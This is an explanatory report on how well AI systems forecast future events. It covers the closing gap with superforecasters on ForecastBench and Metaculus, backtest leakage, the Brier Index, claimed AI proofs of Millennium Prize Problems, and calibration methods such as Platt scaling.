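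A base rate is a good guide when there are many similar past cases and the same causes still apply. Neither condition holds here, because there was only one solution and a person found it. Extending a trend makes more sense when people have measured the same quantity repeatedly and the forecast doesn't reach far beyond the data. Even then, the trend may stop, as with a test score that can't go above 100%.

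A forecaster who is unsure which applies can give some weight to each. Suppose the chance of a solution is 4% in an ordinary year but 50% in a year when AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Someone who considers the second kind of year 20% likely should forecast 13%. A forecast of 5% would imply that the second kind of year is only about 2% likely.

### The rise of forecasting bots

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) extends a trend measured on Metaculus, where AI forecasters were gaining about 0.9 points a month on the site's skill scale. Top professionals were at 36, and the article puts the best AI systems at about 31. At that rate the five-point gap would close in five or six months, so the article predicts parity around the end of the year.

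The figure of 31 is the weak part because it includes a bonus of nine months' progress for systems that guide a general model through a research process, and that estimate was about nine months old. If the bonus were worth only three months, parity would be nearly a year away. Several people in the field thought it was worth more than nine months.

People's earlier forecasts of when AI would match top forecasters had varied widely. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. According to a summary of a February 2026 survey, AI was expected to pass top forecasters "within the next few years", but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report differed greatly from the summary.

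In July, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had reached parity on the institute's own test. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes this. In November, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI forecasters equalled or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. If that is right, Silver's forecast was far too slow, and the trend line was about right or slightly slow.

Also in July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's summer tournament and a 95% chance that one would win before 2030. With about fifty questions and many strong entrants, luck matters a lot, and even a bot as good as the best people would usually lose. The 15% therefore doesn't necessarily reflect scepticism about the trend.

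The trend may also flatten. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable and people are already near the limit of what can be forecast. Their prediction is consistent with AI matching trained people, but a large and lasting lead for AI would refute it.

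### A 5% forecast and the claimed proofs

Astral Codex Ten's November article says that the bots' success at forecasting doesn't extend to AI progress. For example, it reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. The article gives one figure for both groups and doesn't say what would have counted as a solution.

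The strongest candidate for a solution came on 8 September, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, but still included the caveat "if the result holds up to further scrutiny".

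Lean checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the actual problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined the code and found that it doesn't match the proof in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code represents a solution, which is outside support but not general acceptance.

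Other claims followed in the autumn:

- **Yang–Mills.** On 10 November, five outside physicists whom OpenAI had brought together said they were satisfied with its proof that a theory used in particle physics is mathematically sound. That is only half of the prize problem, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains.
- **Riemann hypothesis.** On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof about prime numbers that he had produced with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified it. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that no outsider has reported checking that the formal statement is the real hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists checked only the code.
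- **Navier–Stokes without an outside force.** Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published this claim on the same day. No outsider had checked it by late November, and part of the numerical evidence was still unreleased.

AI has probably solved at least one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but no AI solution is official. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a solution published in September 2026 could not count before September 2028. The 5% forecast was too high if the question used those rules, but it was probably a miss if a correct proof was enough.

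A forecast that turns out wrong can still have been reasonable when people made it. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model behind the proof had been in training only since late August. Even Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said of the remaining problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

### Earlier forecasts by people

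The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a related question a year earlier. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. Both groups gave a median of about 20% by 2030, and the median expert gave 60% by 2040 (Tetlock and Karger 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

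Those forecasts depended on Clay's recognition and can't be scored yet. Mayland gave a 2% chance by 2027 because of the two-year wait, then 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He put more weight than others did on an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. If the September proof holds, Hassabis was about right on the timing, though the proof didn't come from his company.

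Metaculus forecasts moved in the opposite direction from events. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will solve a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement. Only 14 people had answered by the first date and 17 by the second, so a few answers could account for the change.

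Some low forecasts held up, though a list of famous underestimates would leave them out. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question from clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came.

### One error or many?

Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasts may have no special problem. The abilities of AI systems tend to improve together, so many missed forecasts may come from one mistake, underestimating progress between 2022 and 2026.

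Correlation between outcomes can greatly change how strongly they favour one forecaster over another. Suppose one forecaster gave each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance, a rival gave each 40%, and all ten happened. If the milestones were independent, each would favour the rival by four to one, and together they would favour the rival by about a million to one. If all ten depended on whether one training method worked, they would be a single event and the odds would be only four to one. Likewise, the six models that were all late on OSWorld-Verified missed the same event.

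The reply works well for forecasts made at the same time but less well for forecasts made in successive years, because each year's results gave forecasters a chance to correct their estimate of the pace. If they had used those results properly, the next year's errors should have been about equally likely to be overestimates or underestimates. Astral Codex Ten says that forecasters underestimated progress every year. Four yearly rounds that each favoured the rival by four to one would together favour it by 256 to one, which is far less than a million to one but much stronger evidence than a single surprise. Checking whether the misses were that regular would require scoring every AI question from each year, including those where progress was slow.

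The experts also suggest that forecasters should expect a return to the average. That would follow if a run of lucky breakthroughs caused the misses. If forecasters are using too low a rate of progress, next year's forecasts will also be too low unless they raise the rate.

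## Scoring models on future events with ForecastBench

The surest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, so researchers often run a backtest instead, asking a model to forecast events that have already happened. The model is supposed to use only what people knew at the time, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows how easily information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

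### How a backtest gives away the answer

If a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040, and says they can already grade your answer, the correct answer is yes. If nobody had found any by 2035, the traveller couldn't grade your answer yet, because someone could still find it before 2040.

A backtest can reveal the answer to a question by including only questions that have already been resolved. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher in 2025 can use that question because her death settled it. A "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore infer that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health.

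Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one set they examined and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Wu and colleagues' date questions don't meet this standard, because they cover only results that had arrived by March 2026.

The answers to questions written afterwards from news articles can be guessed for another reason, which is that the news mostly reports things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set right.

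Search engines also leak later information, even with a date limit. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article about how America's Electoral College works, probably because the search engine had learned the connection from the events of January 2021. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October 2024.

Researchers can avoid some of this by testing a model only on events after its training data ended, but the published end dates aren't reliable. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues prompted it with a November 2023 cutoff, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month between the American and Chinese presidents. The press had already discussed the visit in October, so the answer may have been a guess. A model's release date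 is a safer limit, but it leaves fewer events to test on.

### Two ways to detect leakage

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measure what a model remembers by withholding any evidence it could reason from. They give Meta's Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and its recall score is the total probability it assigns to "up" and "down".

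Kodak is an extreme example. In July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name, ticker and that date, the model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". A correct forecast in a backtest that included the loan headline could therefore come from memory.

The average recall score was well above zero throughout the years covered by the model's training data, and fell almost to zero once that data ended in December 2023. To find out whether memory also affected ordinary forecasts from headlines, Gao and colleagues used this regression:

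next-day return = constant + a × forecast + b × recall + c × (forecast × recall) + error

If c is positive, the forecasts predict returns better on days when the model's recall is higher. It was positive in the years before the cutoff, when a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about a third.

Another possible reason is that headlines matter more on heavily reported days, which are also the days a model is most likely to remember. But the model's answers to the date-only question also predicted returns, and those answers can't have come from a headline. In 2024, c was indistinguishable from zero. This is consistent with the memory explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because recall was so close to zero that year that it barely varied.

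Another approach tests whether a model can follow an instruction to forget. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tell a model to ignore all information from after 15 May 2002. They give today's date as 15 May 2005, provide the current American interest rate, growth and inflation, and ask for the interest rate a year later. In a second prompt, they keep the same statistics and 2002 limit but set today's date long after the model's release.

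A model that used no information from after 2002 should give much the same range of answers to both. None of the tested models did, which suggests that they were using information about 2005 and 2006. Some of the difference could be legitimate, because an economist who knew nothing after 2002 might reasonably trust the central bank's habits from the 1990s less for a date decades later than for 2005.

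Their second test moves the limit up to the date of the forecast to check for a subtler problem. A model's training data includes the speeches, policy debates and other background of the years it covers, but not of later years. A backtest can therefore make a model look better than it will be in use, even if no outcome leaks.

### Asking only about the future

ForecastBench avoids leaked outcomes by asking about events that haven't happened. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced it as a regularly updated test for comparing forecasting systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs it. Every two weeks there is a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions, divided equally between two types:

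- **Dataset questions**, which a program writes from templates and public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days.
- **Market questions**, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

ForecastBench updates its scores every night as questions resolve. A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found that scores based on less time were unreliable.

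That leaderboard, called the tournament, allows search, extra training and combinations of models. For market questions, the standard prompt includes the market's price from about ten days before forecasts are due. A separate baseline leaderboard tests plain models without tools or prices.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says this design leaves no risk of training contamination. The outcomes can't be in the training data, but a model can still find other people's forecasts of them. Paleka and colleagues warned that a system could match a human crowd by looking up the crowd's answer.

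### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round of ForecastBench questions in July 2024. The systems now ranked against them have answered later rounds, so the two groups' ordinary Brier scores aren't directly comparable.

For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty from forecasters who took part in multiple rounds. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.08 in one round and a model scored 0.10. In a later round, the same model scored 0.15 and a new system scored 0.12. The later questions appear to be 0.05 harder, so the new system's score is equivalent to 0.07 in the earlier round, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.08.

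This works only if the model that took part in both rounds was equally good in each. If it did worse in the later round because its knowledge was out of date, the later questions would look harder than they were and the new system would get too much credit. The institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty one year after its training data ends. Comparing a new system with the superforecasters then requires a chain of models, and each link adds uncertainty.

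For market questions, difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus reconstructed the calculation from the published code and data. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. The program subtracts this margin from the market's average score on all the questions in the tournament, which was 0.0769 in August 2026:

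0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596

The leaderboard has reported scores as a Brier Index since March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The square root of 0.0596 is about 0.244, which gives the superforecasters an index of 75.6 on market questions. This is the score a forecaster would get by giving the correct outcome of every question a 75.6% probability, not the percentage of questions the superforecasters got right.

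The index isn't a proper scoring rule, although Kučinskas and colleagues first said it was. For a single question, it depends only on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. After a reader pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged it and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking. The reward for exaggerating should also be tiny in practice, because the program averages the Brier scores over many questions before taking the square root.

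A forecaster's index can also change without any new forecasts. For example, the superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because newer questions raised the market's average score, although their margin over the market hadn't changed. An index can therefore be compared with another forecaster's on the same date, but not with the same forecaster's from months earlier.

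### From October 2025 to July 2026

In October 2025, the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, or about 71.5 on the index. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, or about 68.2. By then, several models had passed the public's median forecast, which had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

The gap then narrowed:

| Date | Questions | Best AI system | Superforecasters |
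|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | All | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| March 2026 | All | 67.9 | 70.6 |
| April 2026 | Market only | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| August 2026 | Market only | 76.6 | 75.6 |

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. On 29 June, a system from Cassi AI became the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and uses one model to combine forecasts from several others. In its July announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute also counted systems from xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

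The institute had expected this to take longer. In October 2025 it extended the trend in a straight line to predict parity in November 2026, and in March 2026 the same method gave May 2027. July 2026 fell inside both 95% intervals (December 2025 to January 2028, and April 2026 to May 2028). But as Kučinskas and colleagues point out, those intervals assume that progress continues in a straight line. In February, Metaculus (2026) similarly projected that AI would pass the site's professional forecasters by mid-2027 on its own test of plain models.

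### What "statistically indistinguishable" means here

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between their scores would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figures are between 14% and 16%. None of these gaps is large enough to rule out equal accuracy, but the systems and the superforecasters may still differ, because enough noise can make even a large difference in accuracy statistically undetectable.

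The comparison is noisy because market questions make up half of the overall score, and the superforecasters have only 57 resolved ones. The superforecasters' margin over the market was 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's was 0.0220, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. The intervals largely overlap, and the institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

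The two margins also come from different markets, because the superforecasters beat market prices from July 2024 and Cassi beat prices from 2026. Prices may have become more or less accurate since 2024, which would have made Cassi's margin harder or easier to achieve. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had received a favourable mix of questions, and correcting for the mix barely changed their margin, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

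Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it makes some reasonable objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without teams, although research has found that forecasters do best in teams. About eight people answered each question, while even a small paid project at the company uses at least 16. AI developers, by contrast, now know the templates and data sources for the dataset questions and can prepare for them.

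Early leads may also disappear. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. A month later, after more questions had resolved, only one did. By July, 17 AI entries ranked above them, so the lead on this type of question now looks much more solid.

The best systems therefore seem to be about as accurate as a group of superforecasters working quickly and separately in 2024. No one yet knows whether they match superforecasters at their best. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, in which people and current systems would answer the same questions, but it doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

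### Does anyone beat the price?

Because the standard prompt includes the market price, a model can do quite well by copying it. GPT-4.5 apparently did this, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and 26 of 122 matched exactly. So half of the score that made it the best language model in October 2025 came mostly from human traders.

Dominus calculated that an entrant who always submitted the price in the prompt would have had a market index of 70.9 in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. The institute's test models had a typical index of 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 they would have got by always answering 50%. With the price they reached 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it.

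In a stricter comparison, Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. The market was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and none was significantly more accurate than the market after a correction for the number of tests.

The 442 entries lost to the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they had been shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. A model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score worse than the newer price and could be counted among the 442. This makes the comparison too harsh on systems that can't look up the latest price, though it is fair to those that can.

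Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real advantage. A single entrant with no real advantage would have had a 0.4% chance of doing as well as Cassi and a 1.7% chance of doing as well as the superforecasters. But with this many entries, about two would do that well by luck.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve to be judged separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was already doing so well on much of the same data.

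None of this contradicts the parity claim, as Dominus also says. Cassi and the superforecasters could be equally good and both only slightly better than the market. But it changes what parity means on these questions, because everyone started from a market price that already gave most of the answer.

### Bots and people on the same questions

Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for question difficulty. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, the site's seasonal tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times reported that AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil, restrictions on data centres and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

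In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. One win doesn't show that 15% was wrong. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the winning bot, which finished ahead of bots from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Good forecasting bots may have become easy to build, or luck may have played a large part in the order of the top entrants.

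First place is weak evidence of forecasting skill because contests can reward gambling. Suppose twenty questions all depend on an election that could go either way. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes that one side will win, and answers every question with 0% or 100%, gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score of 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is much worse, but half the time the gambler beats every honest entrant. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who aimed to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. Nothing suggests that Liang's bot did this, and luck is a less likely explanation for three AIs in the top five than for one.

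The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best either. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says forecasting agents are now close to human performance but calls the cup placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

A more careful comparison comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots answered the same questions. In the next table, a negative score means that the professionals did better, and zero would be a tie:

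| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is tiny, and equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. That figure implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team could still be moderately better, but the large gaps of early 2025 have clearly gone.

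Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which shows that their quality also varied a lot. A few AI systems therefore matched the professionals when combined into a team, but the average entrant did not.

Some developers also bet real money against the market. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September from an initial $100,000, and that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Dominus found that few entrants beat the market price, so a long record of such profits would be impressive. But FutureSearch's gain is small and covers only a few months, and the Preseen developer's return is one of the best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical bot would earn.

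### What plain models do without search

Most people don't use a specialised system that searches for an hour and combines several models. Two tests on market questions show how well models forecast from what they learned in training. One is KalshiBench, the set of 300 Kalshi questions from Nel's December 2025 study. The other, by Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and gave the models only the question. In the next table, skill is the percentage by which a model's Brier score improves on always forecasting the base rate:

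| Model | Test | Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | KalshiBench | 0.227 | 0.240 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Polymarket | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polymarket | 0.186 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Polymarket | 0.189 | 0.217 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Polymarket | 0.192 | 0.216 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Polymarket | 0.210 | 0.216 | 3% |
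| Qwen2.5 7B | Polymarket | 0.234 | 0.216 | −8% |

The Claude models' forecasts contained a little information about how the questions would resolve. The base rate is a slightly demanding standard, because nobody could have known it exactly before the events resolved. Li and colleagues didn't compare the models' forecasts with Polymarket's prices, so the results don't show how far they were from the best achievable forecasts.

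The table leaves out the other four KalshiBench models because they probably gave their confidence in their own answer, even though Nel had asked for the probability of "yes". Another of Nel's results supports this explanation. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence above 90%, the event happened only 34% of the time, but the model's yes-or-no answer was right 72% of the time. This is possible if many of its confident answers were "no".

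Judging the models by their yes-or-no answers avoids the mix-up, and they are still overconfident. Of the answers they gave with more than 90% confidence, between 15% and 32% were wrong, depending on the model, even though they were explicitly prompted to be calibrated. Claude Opus 4.5's probabilities were too extreme in both directions. Events it gave a probability below 10% happened 19% of the time, and those it gave more than 90% happened 70% of the time, though these figures come from only 36 and 20 forecasts, respectively.

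Some models may have seen the outcomes of the Polymarket events they were asked to forecast in their training data. Li and colleagues counted events from 30 June 2025 onwards as coming after the models' training, but they list training data that ends in July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.1 was the only Claude model whose training data ended before the events, in March 2025. It also had the best score, so any leaked outcomes don't seem to have helped the others much.

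The newer Claude models weren't more accurate, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1. This is consistent with the rapid progress on ForecastBench and Metaculus, where most of the leading systems can search for news. The models in this test couldn't, so better research skills wouldn't have helped them much.

Ordinary assistants with search are probably somewhere in between. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems. Even those systems adjust their probabilities further before submitting them.

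### Conditional, causal and long-range forecasts

In ForecastBench, models only estimate the probability of yes-or-no events, so the benchmark can't detect narrow ranges like those GPT-4o gave for stock returns. The institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, in which a model gives the value that the outcome has a stated chance, such as 10%, of falling below. It doesn't appear to have published results from these by early December.

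Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the next election. These are harder to score because a question has no outcome if its condition never comes true. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A year later, experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, and they were preparing a new test.

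Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer what the person wants to know. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak before the election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. A recession follows 70% of the time after a weak economy and 20% after a strong one, whoever wins. Then

chance of a recession if the opposition wins = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 53%

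chance of a recession if it loses = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 33%

Both forecasts are correct, but the election has no effect on the economy. The forecasts differ by 20 points because the opposition tends to win when a recession is already likely. A voter who inferred from these well-calibrated forecasts that an opposition victory would raise the chance of a recession by 20 points would be projecting beyond the evidence.

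An AI could try to separate cause from coincidence by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but not for a model. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. We can't observe what would have happened if, for example, the other side had won, so there is no outcome to score that forecast against.

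Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can measure the true effect of a decision by reloading a saved game, changing that decision and playing on many times. The experiment could show whether a model is less accurate on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones, though a model that forecasts well in the game might still fail in the real world.

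ForecastBench scores mostly measure short-range forecasting. Some of its questions run for up to ten years, but only resolved questions count towards the scores, and most of those have short horizons. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Good results over these periods may not carry over to longer ones. GPT-4o's forecasts of stock returns were moderately too high for the next month, but over ten years they implied that an investment would grow 125-fold. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts that span years, although capable AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this.

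Instead of waiting ten years, researchers could run another backtest, but to avoid leakage they would need a model that had never read anything about the period it was forecasting. Some groups have trained models only on text from before a given date. One that Gao and colleagues mention has 4 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the Qwen3 model in the stock experiments. If a model that small forecast the following decades badly, the reason might be its size rather than how far ahead it was forecasting.

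## Training and adjusting models to give calibrated probabilities

Developers can improve a model's probabilities either by adjusting its answers with a formula, which is called recalibration and leaves the model unchanged, or by training the model on events whose outcomes they already know.

### One formula for two opposite faults

Platt scaling is a common recalibration formula. It works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are 0 for a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The formula multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a constant, and the result is then converted back to a probability:

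new log-odds = slope × old log-odds + constant

A forecast of 70% has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, and log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying the log-odds by a slope of 1.5, with no constant added, gives 1.271, which is a probability of 78%. A slope of 0.5 gives 0.424, or 60%.

A slope above 1 moves every forecast away from 50%, which helps a model that hedges, and a slope below 1 does the opposite, which helps an overconfident one. The constant raises or lowers all forecasts, which helps when they are too low or too high overall. For example, with a slope of 1, a constant of −0.5 lowers 50% to 38% and 70% to 59%.

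A program usually chooses the two numbers by searching for the pair that gives the best log score on questions that have already resolved. This only works if the model's new forecasts have the same fault as its old ones.

### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from an AI group at the investment firm Bridgewater, built on OpenAI's o3. Ten agents work on the same question separately. Each decides what to search for, reads the results and can search again before giving a probability. A supervising agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements, such as two different base rates, and runs searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's new probability if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten agents' probabilities. The last step is Platt scaling with a slope of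 √3, about 1.73, and no constant.

Alur and colleagues measured the parts on 498 ForecastBench questions:

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the agents search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Adding the supervisor to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Applying Platt scaling to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

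These are separate comparisons, so the gains can't be added together. The paper gives the complete system a score of 0.1076, the same as the plain average after Platt scaling. Either the supervisor's small gain disappeared after recalibration, or the paper lists one of the two scores under the wrong setup.

Averaging helps for a simple mathematical reason. For several forecasts of the same event,

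average squared error = squared error of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose two agents forecast 50% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. The average forecast's squared error can't exceed the agents' average squared error, though the best agent may beat it. The gain of 0.0042 in the table implies that the forecasts of AIA's agents were typically six or seven percentage points from their average.

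More elaborate ways of combining the forecasts did worse than averaging. A model that read all ten and wrote its own forecast without searching scored 0.1168. It apparently did worse because it gave outlying forecasts too much weight. A model that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191.

The complete system scored slightly better than superforecasters on these questions, 0.1076 against 0.1110, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it scored worse than the market price, 0.1258 against 0.1106. A blend of the two with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

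Both tests were backtests, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they assumed that the system had no skill on any question with at least five suspected leaks, its score before recalibration got worse by less than 0.001. They also tested the system on 64 market questions that were still open when it answered. It scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, which is far worse than it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

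### Hedging, or a side effect of averaging?

Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of post-training, and that changing the prompt did little to stop it. They say models often forecast about 60% for an event whose true probability is 85%. If so, a slope of √3 corrects only a small part of the error, because it moves 60% to 67%.

One of the two examples of hedging is fairly convincing. o3 had to forecast whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month. It put the chance of the record surviving any given week above 99%, then "shaved" its forecast from 98% to 97% to cover unknown risks. Some caution was reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell within that month, but the model had already allowed for major meets. In the other example, o3 gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month. The index had risen in about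 61% of past months, so this forecast was hardly a hedge.

Averaging can also make forecasts too moderate, even if every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, and forecast 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. AIA's ten agents search separately, so averaging may be part of the reason its forecasts need a slope above 1.

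Alur and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' median forecasts. The slope that improved those forecasts most was 1.72, almost the same as the one AIA uses, though the best slope for AIA would have been 2.27. A slope above 1 therefore isn't enough to show a fault peculiar to language models.

The models that Dai and colleagues tested, which forecast without searching for news, were instead overconfident. Averaging ten answers from Qwen3-32B reduced its calibration error (ECE) only from 0.111 to 0.097, perhaps because repeated answers without search all draw on the same evidence.

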